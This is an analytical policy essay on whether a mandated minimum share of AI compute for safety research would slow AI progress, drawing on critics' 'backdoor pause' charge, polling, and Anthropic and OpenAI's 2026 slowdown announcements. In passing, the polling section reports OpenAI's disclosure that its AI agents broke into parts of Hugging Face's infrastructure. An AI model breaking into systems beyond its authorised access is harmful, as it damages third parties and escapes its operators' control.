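The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wants an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligent AI. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants governments to stop the training of the most powerful models until companies can build them safely and under democratic control. Neither has a good reason to settle for a moderate floor, because it would still allow a developer to train a dangerous model with the compute not reserved for safety.

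Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* includes the view that "pacing is nowhere near enough" among the reactions to Amodei's first essay. People who hold this view think no division of compute is safe if part of it still goes toward building superintelligence, since one failure could be permanent. Raising the minimum safety share would therefore not be enough for them.

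*Keep The Future Human* argues that AI built as a tool would still support an enormous industry under caps on compute meant to prevent superintelligence. A floor differs from such caps because it sets no upper limit on capabilities.

An organization that wants a halt might still support a floor if it thought nothing stronger could pass. It would then intend the floor to slow AI capabilities, though a small floor would slow them very little. Whether its support was deceptive would depend on what it told lawmakers and the public. MIRI and PauseAI, which want a halt, campaign for one openly.

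Supporters with different final goals can also back the same temporary measure. Dean and Larsen name both Plan A and MIRI's Plan S, a proposed international agreement, as possible successors to their year of reduced capability research, so a supporter of either plan could want the 15% cap now.

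## The charge that safety floors are a backdoor pause

No prominent critic appears to have made this charge against a numerical safety floor, perhaps because no such floor has come close to becoming law. Critics have made this charge, or a similar one, against safety plans, testing before release, and limits on AI that improves itself. Supporters of a floor would probably have to answer similar objections, though a complaint about a testing agency may not apply to a required share of compute.

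The charge usually mixes four claims:

- The rule would slow AI progress.
- Its authors want it to slow progress and hide this.
- It would hand the lead in AI to China.
- It would protect established companies from competitors.

David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI czar, made versions of all four in August 2026. He was criticizing a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, which Amodei supported, for an industry body that would test models before release. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes Sacks as saying that calling the body self-regulating was "a total fig leaf" for a government agency. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licenses, and said it would "slow us down horribly". He added that "China's gonna win if we do this" and that the result would be "pure regulatory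 capture", meaning that the regulator would serve the companies it was supposed to control.

### How the charge developed

The investor Marc Andreessen made the claim about established companies as early as 2023, when he said on a podcast that "big companies basically want a government-protected cartel" (Fortune, 2023). He was talking about AI regulation in general, and feared that only companies with large legal and policy staffs could stay in the business.

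The 2024 fight over California's SB 1047 was also about speed. The bill would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. It set no minimum share of compute for safety. Opponents argued that it would slow innovation and discourage companies from releasing open-weight models, since a developer can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting partly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. This objection is almost the opposite of the claim that the bill would harm small companies.

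The open-weight argument returned in 2026 with the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that covers safety plans and incident reports, and would license only the very largest developers. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi describes an early analysis that found the bill would not end open-source AI but still condemned the bill because a regulator could later change the thresholds. thezvi finds this objection exasperating. The same objection to a safety floor would be more justified, because AI Futures Project says it would raise the percentage if the floor worked.

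In May 2025 Sacks said that Anthropic exaggerated legitimate concerns and that "there is an agenda here". In October he accused the company of pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" in its lobbying as a whole. That year Leading the Future, a political group that Andreessen's firm helps fund, campaigned against the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, a law on safety plans and incident reports. The group argued that state laws of this kind would slow American progress and help China.

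When Anthropic suggested in June 2026 that the world might benefit from a slowdown, people were suspicious partly because they thought the company was advertising. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", or promoting its products by stressing how dangerous they are.

On September 12, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within a span of nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Sacks replied "go ahead" the next day in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes at length. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier and needed nobody's permission to slow down, and that if they insisted on regulation first, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

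A backdoor pause is a slowdown that its supporters present as a safety rule. Sacks suspected the reverse, that the companies wanted a rule that protects them and were presenting it as a slowdown. He had no objection to the slowdown.

President Trump objected to it. He said that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and later in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* attributes his position to fear of losing ground to China. He was rejecting slowdowns and guardrails in general, so he didn't need to show that anyone had hidden anything.

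Amodei's second essay, in November, revived the argument about competition. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces a parody in which he asks for his competitors to slow down "enough for Anthropic to stay ahead". Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, that rules for companies with armies of lawyers would let those companies write the rules and shut others out. Both were reacting to a plan for testing, outside evaluators and a waiting period before a new model may help build its successor, not to a minimum safety share. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that, instead of capping compute, Amodei would prefer to block models that pass a capability threshold without matching progress on safety.

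### Whether a floor would slow progress

A binding safety floor is open to the charge of being a backdoor pause whenever some of its compute comes from capability research. Supporters who deny this are wrong, because the floor then leaves less compute for capability research.

The best case for the claim is that rules add up. In *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), Andreessen argues that many of the biggest barriers to progress are regulation, policy choices and infrastructure, not technology. Someone who agrees will count a floor as one more barrier, however small. An opponent of floors can also point out that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model "very substantial". On Gan's clock, a 15% floor taken entirely from capability research causes a delay of almost exactly six weeks.

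The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic delayed its model alone. A six-week delay matters much more to a company when its rivals keep going than when the whole industry waits. But the delay is the same for patients who need a medical discovery, because the companies' ranking doesn't matter to them.

Sacks's argument about speed applies poorly to safety floors. He expects models to wait in a queue for approval, and points out that the drug and aviation regulators take years to approve new products. A floor creates no queue, since a developer that keeps its safety share can release a model whenever it likes. Fortune (2026) replied to him that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. This is true but doesn't address speed, since drug companies thrived after 1962 even though new drugs arrived more slowly.

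Supporters of a safety floor have a better reply, which is to concede that it would slow capabilities and argue that the slowdown would be small. That case is much easier to make for a 10% floor than for a 50% floor.

### Whether supporters hide a wish to slow AI

The evidence that supporters of a floor secretly want a pause is weak. AI Futures Project lists a temporary pause as its first and simplest option, a stopgap until rules that let training resume are ready. Minimum compute shares come next. In that sequence the floor is a way out of a pause, and people hiding their wish for a pause would be unlikely to list one first. Hassabis was also open about a possible slowdown. Business Standard reports that the testing body he proposed in July could eventually coordinate one if risks became severe. When Sacks called that body a fig leaf, he was accusing its supporters of hiding government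 control, not a pause.

The suspicion is more justified about later steps, such as the gradual tightening that Calero discusses. In June 2026, Amodei asked for mandatory testing and wrote that even more aggressive regulation might be needed if AI became more of a threat, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Someone who dislikes the later steps has a reason to oppose the first one, even if everyone involved is honest.

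Amodei wrote on X that summer that Anthropic tries to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" while helping smaller ones, and gave California's SB 53 as an example. Critics could also read "slow down" as an admission that even a disclosure law was meant to slow AI. But Amodei was answering the accusation that Anthropic wants rules that keep out competitors, so he more likely meant that such laws burden the leading companies most.

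A fixed percentage is a poor way to hide a slowdown, because anyone who knows roughly how developers use their compute can estimate how much it takes from capability research. A slowdown would be easier to hide if a regulator could raise the percentage without a vote or rewrite the definition of safety research.

### Whether a floor would hand China the lead

The best argument for this claim is that American rules don't bind foreign competitors. Its strength depends on how long the delay is compared with the American lead. Amodei says US developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, which is less than IFP's 13 months. If the lead is six months and China keeps to its schedule, the simple formula implies that a 15% floor would cut the lead to about four months and a 25% floor to less than two. The claim is therefore a serious objection only to a high floor.

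AI Futures Project replies that a domestic slowdown would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have less to copy or steal. thezvi agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China, and thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does. Amodei mostly means export controls on chips, which are a separate policy. If Congress passed a floor without them, the objection would be stronger.

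Sacks's two statements are hard to reconcile. If slowing down would let China win, it would do so whether the companies slowed voluntarily or under a rule, yet a month after his warning he told the two leading companies to go ahead and slow down. He did add that they had to take into account that China was unlikely to join a global agreement. His best defense is probably that a company can abandon its own restraint immediately if China catches up, while a regulator can't lift a rule that quickly. Legislators could address this by suspending the floor if the lead over China fell below a stated size. AI Futures Project proposes limits on risk that the government could similarly relax if China accelerated.

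### Whether a floor would protect established companies

A safety floor is set as a percentage of a developer's research, so it favors large companies less than the fixed costs of drug approval do. But keeping compute records and having them audited may cost a small developer about as much as a large one.

The table shows what share of its research budget each developer would lose to the rule if the floor were 15% of research spending and each developer spent $20 million a year on records and audits. The $20 million is only an assumption.

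| Research budget | Safety share before the floor | Extra safety research | Records and audits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 15% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| $10 billion | 6% | 9% | 0.2% | 9.2% |
| $200 million | 15% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| $200 million | 6% | 9% | 10% | 19% |

The floor requires large and small developers to shift the same fraction of their budgets to safety if they start from the same share. Auditing takes a larger fraction of a small developer's budget, and can cost it more than the safety research. The gap is widest when the large developer already meets the floor and the small one doesn't. In that case, the large developer loses 0.2% of its budget and the small one loses 19%.

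A low floor gives critics their best argument about competition. If large developers already met it, as Anthropic probably would at 5% of research compute, its main effect on the industry would be paperwork, which would burden small companies most.

Exempting small developers solves most of this problem. Amodei says Anthropic has always tried to do so, and notes that SB 53 has a $500 million threshold. He says Anthropic objected to SB 1047 because its threshold was lower. If a floor exempted developers with research budgets below $500 million, audits in the example would cost no covered developer more than 4% of its budget. A floor with an exemption could even reduce the leaders' lead.

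An exemption could also discourage growth, as the 50-employee threshold did in France. Suppose a 15% floor covers any developer with more than 100 units of research compute. A company with no safety research that grew from 99 units to 101 would have to devote about 15 units to it. If the floor applied only to compute above 100 units, the company would have to devote only 0.15 units. A developer with 10,000 units would still have to devote 1,485 units instead of 1,500, so the change would barely weaken the rule for the largest developers, where it matters most.

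Legislators also have to decide how to measure size. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI rules should cover large companies rather than particular models, partly because thresholds based on a model's training compute may quickly become out of date. A floor fits this approach because it already applies to a company's whole compute budget.

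Although the requirement is proportional to size, a leader with many customers and plenty of money can protect its capability research more easily than a start-up between funding rounds can. This is a stronger argument against safety floors than the one some critics make about lawyers and paperwork. An exemption protects the smallest companies, but not a covered challenger that is trying to catch the leader. A minimum share for customers would reduce the leader's advantage without removing it.

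Le Pogam's worry that established companies will write the rules also applies to safety floors, because someone has to define safety research and check that companies are doing it. A large developer could lobby for a definition that fits the work it already does. Sacks claims that METR, which evaluates AI companies, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". If evaluators with such ties decided which projects counted, competitors would have reason to complain even if every decision was fair. One of Fist and colleagues' conditions for any AI policy is that it avoid a regulatory apparatus that could concentrate power in a few companies. A floor is less risky in this respect than a licensing agency, since the same percentage applies to everyone and enforcement is mostly counting chip time, but favoritism could still enter through the definition of safety research.

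Anthropic's other positions are some evidence that it isn't trying to shut out competitors. A company that wanted protection would usually ask for a federal law that overrides state laws and shields it from lawsuits if it complies, as compliance with FDA rules once shielded medical device makers. Amodei opposes both provisions, according to thezvi, though he could still change his mind when Congress writes a bill.

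The word "cartel" also raises an antitrust question. Sacks told Amodei and Altman to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended, but in the same post advised them to "agree not to build" superintelligence. Felstead (2026) warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that antitrust law may forbid such an agreement between competitors. Holland & Knight adds that the existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection.

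Each company could lawfully slow down alone, but it would lose ground to its rivals. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI even said in its 2025 safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. A legal floor would need no agreement among competitors, so it is less open to the cartel accusation than the voluntary pacing Sacks recommended.

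### Why the charge is hard to rebut, and whether motive matters

Some supporters of safety floors do want a slowdown, which leaves the others without a good answer to the charge. If a supporter says the aim is only more safety research, an opponent can quote AI Futures Project to the contrary. If the supporter admits to wanting a slowdown, that confirms the charge. Proposing a modest percentage doesn't settle the matter, since an opponent can call it a first step. thezvi notices the same pattern among critics of the FRONTIER Act, who still say the bill is meant to kill open source after hearing that it puts no restrictions on open models in practice.

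Supporters of a safety floor can answer the charge better by writing limits into the law than by stating their intentions. For example, the law could fix a percentage that only a new vote can raise, or include an expiry date. Such limits would reassure people who fear a gradual tightening. Supporters who want that tightening would have to give it up, so a supporter's willingness to accept the limits is better evidence of intent than a denial.

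A supporter's motive doesn't change what a rule does. A 15% floor removes the same amount of compute from capability research whether its author hopes for a pause, wants more safety research or owns shares in Anthropic. Sacks himself reasons this way when the rule is voluntary. He told the companies to go ahead with slowing down even though he wrote that their wish to do so was partly self-interested, because they could be liable for damage from a cyberattack and customers want predictable models.

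His point about self-interest also supports another objection, that a floor may be unnecessary. In The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, says his lab is "rapidly scaling up" the share of its effort that goes to alignment. If liability and customers push every developer's safety share above the floor, the floor will not change what they do. Supporters can answer that it would then burden developers little and would still constrain any developer that fell behind.

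Motive matters when the public has to rely on someone's judgment. Outsiders can't check most of what companies report about their unreleased models, and Sacks concedes that he doesn't see what the companies see in the lab. If a company that would gain from a floor is also the main source of evidence that the danger is real, people should want someone independent to confirm that evidence. Motive also matters for whoever gets to raise the percentage or define safety research. The adjustable floor that AI Futures Project prefers leaves many more of these decisions open than a fixed one would.

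Opponents have interests too. Hot Air advises readers to ask where people's interests lie before judging what they do. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, and Sacks is a technology investor, so either might lose money if regulation slowed the industry. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, or change the cost of an audit or the size of the American lead.

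## How the slowdown framing affects acceptance

Supporters of a safety floor can describe it as a requirement to do more safety research or as a way to slow AI down. Some evidence suggests that this choice affects who accepts the rule, but the evidence is weak because the measures people have accepted or rejected differ in substance as well as in name.

### What the polls can and can't show

In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with American competitiveness in technology, surveyed 3,128 US adults about a trade-off close to the one in a minimum safety share. Respondents chose whether the government should prioritize keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI capabilities developed more slowly, or developing capabilities as quickly as possible, even with fewer such rules. Eighty percent chose keeping the rules, 9% chose faster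 development, and the rest were unsure.

So most people don't turn against safety rules just because a question mentions that the rules may slow AI. But the question didn't specify how long the delay would be. It also combined AI safety with data security, which many people want for reasons unrelated to dangerous AI, and it was about keeping rules, whereas a minimum safety share would be a new rule.

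The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, polled 2,000 US adults that autumn about superhuman AI. About 64% said either that nobody should develop it until it is provably safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted fast development without regulation.

The gap between 80% and 64% can't show how much proposing a halt instead of safety rules reduces support, because the two surveys covered different technologies and offered different answers. The 64% also combines people who would accept superhuman AI under some conditions with people who never would. Both surveys took place before the incidents of 2026, so opinion may have changed since. In July of that year, Business Standard reports, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing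 AI models.

Neither survey randomly varied the wording, so neither can isolate the effect of a word. An experiment on a 15% floor would need at least four versions of one question. Two would call the rule a safety requirement and two would call it a slowdown, and one of each pair would also state the expected delay. If the label still affected support among people who had read about the delay, the word itself would be responsible. If about 70% of people supported the rule, the experiment would need roughly 1,300 respondents per version for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, or more than 5,000 in total, well above the size of either 2025 survey.

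### What Anthropic and OpenAI announced on November 30

Some companies now go further than the polls by saying openly that they are slowing down. Anthropic and OpenAI both published long statements on November 30, 2026.

Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Its chief executive said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Smaller research projects continue. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that the company also postponed the general release of some advanced models and restricted internal use of another while it ran more tests.

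Anthropic presented the delay together with an increase in safety work. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. This resembles a safety floor because people who would have worked on capabilities now work on safety. But Anthropic gave a number of people, not a share of compute, and didn't promise to keep them in safety work.

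Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment, and wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days from every frontier developer. Anthropic's voluntary wait is therefore roughly a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it would accept if its rivals had to wait too. This fits the race models, although a company might also start with a short trial to find out how much disruption a wait causes.

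OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but also argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company wants developers to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. It suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, and will publish its own progress on this measure even though this is commercially sensitive.

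Altman wrote that enthusiasm for such limits was "not a natural position" for him, because he loves technological acceleration. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quotes him as saying earlier, in September, that "pacing" doesn't mean "stopping" but does mean accepting slower progress than would otherwise be possible. He thought the slower progress "well worth" accepting.

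Both companies thus admit to slowing down and refuse the word "stopping". Neither statement mentions a minimum share of compute for safety.

### Whether companies prefer a delay to a fixed share

The announcements fit the idea that companies accept delays they set themselves more readily than a fixed share. A company can end its own delay once it is satisfied, whereas a fixed share applies every year and leaves less compute for other things even when the company sees no danger. The company can also keep selling its existing models during a delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic released its Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 models only three weeks before it announced the delay.

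A delay is also harder for outsiders to check than a minimum safety share. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. An auditor could at least use the company's compute records to check compliance with a minimum share. A company should therefore prefer a delay if it wants to keep its options open, but it has more to gain from a minimum share if it wants to prove its restraint to rivals.

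OpenAI's history complicates this account, because in 2023 the company put forward both an explicit slowdown and a fixed share. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grow each year. That slowdown required other developers to agree, whereas OpenAI pledged its fixed share of 20% alone. So a company can find a fixed share easy to announce, though Fortune reported that OpenAI didn't fulfill the pledge.

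Companies may also be falling short of their promise to admit outside evaluators. Amodei and Altman both offered evaluators the same access as employees, but thezvi writes that the companies haven't fully provided it because they also have intellectual property to protect. He doesn't think this requires bad faith, but it does suggest judging what companies accept by what they do several months later.

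The delays and a minimum share can't be compared directly, because the delays were voluntary and the share would be mandatory. Anthropic might resist a compulsory six-week delay as strongly as a compulsory 15% floor. But it doesn't seem to object to all compulsion. Amodei wants regulators to be able to block a model's training and internal use as well as its release, and such a block could burden Anthropic far more than a moderate floor.

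### What companies tell investors

Anthropic described the same delay differently to investors. In share-offering documents filed in October, it disclosed that it had recently chosen to put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month", according to Tech Trenches. It listed the delay among its risks, where it also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Five weeks later, it presented the delay as evidence of responsible leadership. Tech Trenches regards this as marketing, but the two descriptions are compatible, since a delay can be responsible and still cost shareholders money.

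Anthropic went public on November 19 in an offering that raised $81 billion, and its shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the announcement, WPXI reports. The rise is weak evidence of what investors think of a slowdown. They had known about a delay since October, and Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares because the index provider MSCI was adding them to its global indexes at that day's close. Investors also learned from the announcement that Anthropic had found a way to satisfy some of its critics by delaying six weeks, which might cost the company less than the regulation they had feared.

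OpenAI has been more explicit, saying that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September came at a "real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether rival developers apply similar standards. Amodei likewise says that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or a large part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Tech Trenches cites his claim that Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back the Mythos model from February to June. These are the companies' own accounts, and both have reason to emphasize their sacrifices.

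Randall (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* that OpenAI's Altman considered a stock market listing "ill-advised", while Anthropic went ahead with one.

The effect of a floor is harder to play down when a developer is publicly listed. If a binding floor materially slowed the developer's progress, it would probably have to tell investors, as Anthropic did with its delay. That legal document would contradict supporters who had promised that the floor would slow nothing, and it would come from a company with no reason to make itself look bad.

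### What governments have accepted

President Trump has made the sharpest distinction between safety and slowing down. Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* reports that in September he rejected calls to slow AI, saying that the United States had to keep its lead over China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". At the end of the month he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology companies. The Associated Press reported that he said the companies were agreeing to "self-police", and that he vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

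The accord that Trump accepted contains very little that would slow anyone, so his acceptance does not show that he would accept any safety measure as long as nobody called it a slowdown. He called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, and it includes internal controls and audits but no minimum share of compute for safety. Amodei says the steps it calls for are similar to his proposal for evaluators inside companies, the part of his September plan that restricts compute the least. Trump may have accepted the accord for what it leaves out rather than for its name. A binding floor described in the same language could still meet the objection about China.

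Legislators haven't tested the question either, since none of the main provisions of SB 53, the RAISE Act or the FRONTIER Act reserves compute for safety research. Amodei supports three other bills in Congress, on chips and export controls. They deal with who can obtain compute, while a minimum safety share would govern how its owners use it.

Amodei's outline for a law has five principles. Three concern risk assessments, testing and evaluators, which a legislator could support without wanting AI to slow down. The other two are speed limits on AI that improves itself and pacing the frontier. If Congress adopted the first three but not the other two, that would be better evidence of an aversion to slowdowns than anything available so far, because the same sponsor would have offered all five in one package.

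International agreements are no further along. After the September summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and further talks with China. Incident reports could one day help verify a slowdown, but they don't commit either country to a division of compute.

### Who controls the label

Supporters can't control how others describe their proposals. Amodei wrote in September that pacing does not mean halting progress, but two days later the investor publication InvestmentNews summarized the debate as "calls for AI development pause". When Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* called it "a pause", although a company could keep training and selling models throughout.

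In the November announcement, Anthropic offered more safety staff, better security and a delay, and most headlines likewise led with the delay. A minimum safety share would probably get the same coverage. If a law tripled safety research and postponed new models by six weeks, the headline "Congress slows AI" would be accurate, and it would interest readers more than one about research budgets.

Admitting to a slowdown doesn't end suspicion. OpenAI used the word "pacing" when it held back some of its development in August. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, lists the cynical explanations that followed: the leading companies wanted to keep others out, needed to cut their spending before going public, or had run out of compute. Siegler also allows that the companies may simply have been frightened by what their models could do.

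### Presenting a floor as an investment in safety

A minimum safety share can gain wider support when it is described as a commitment to safety research rather than as a slowdown. Someone who wants AI as soon as possible may still think developers do too little to make it safe. A company can adopt the policy without waiting for its rivals, and an agreement to invest in safety research carries less antitrust risk than an agreement to slow down. The safety research description is also accurate for minimum shares that are very low or that take their compute from serving customers.

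But this presentation commits its supporters to those versions of the floor. If a law's stated purpose is only to increase safety research, a company that meets the floor with compute taken from customers has fulfilled that purpose. Supporters who then ask for a minimum customer share, so that the compute comes from capability research instead, would reveal a second purpose they had not stated.

Supporters of a floor could lose considerable trust if they play down the slowdown and are found out. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that playing it down raises support by 10 percentage points if nobody notices, but exposure leaves support 20 points lower than openness from the start would have. Concealment then raises expected support only if the chance of exposure is below one third. For a percentage floor, the chance is almost certainly much higher, because the delay is easy to estimate. With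 a chance that high, concealment would be worthwhile only if exposure did very little damage.

The damage could also spread to other safety measures. Pre-release testing and incident reporting depend on the public believing what safety advocates say about risks that few people can check. An advocate caught hiding a six-week delay would be less credible when warning about a dangerous model.

### Stating that a floor slows capabilities

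Amodei's September essay is an example of the alternative, which is to call for a slowdown openly. Amodei asked for "not just investing in risk prevention, but pacing the rate of capabilities advancement", and added that progress would still seem fast. Someone who presents a minimum safety share this way can openly ask for rules that stop developers from avoiding the slowdown, and their case isn't weakened if an opponent calculates the delay.

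Openly describing minimum safety shares as a slowdown would lose the support of people who reject any slowdown, who currently include the president. It would also increase the antitrust risk of any agreement between companies.

Another risk is promising too much. People who support a floor because they want a slowdown may expect a delay of a year or two, but a moderate floor would cause a far shorter delay, or none. They would have as good a reason to feel misled as people who were told that the floor would slow nothing. They might also stop campaigning for stronger measures because they believed they had already won one.

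Supporters of a floor would do better to state both effects with numbers and say what they depend on. For the developer with the 50/5/45 split, they could say that a 15% floor would triple safety research and delay more capable models by between zero and about six weeks, depending mostly on where the compute came from. For a floor of one third of all compute, they would have to say that the delay could reach about five months. Some people who would accept the first floor would reject the second because of the longer possible delay.

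This approach probably loses some support at the start. But the people who remain have agreed to the slowdown as well as the research, so they are less likely to stop supporting the floor when the first delayed model makes the news. The Gallup result gives some reason to think there would be many of them. A poll question about rules in general can't establish whether they would accept a particular delay to a particular product.
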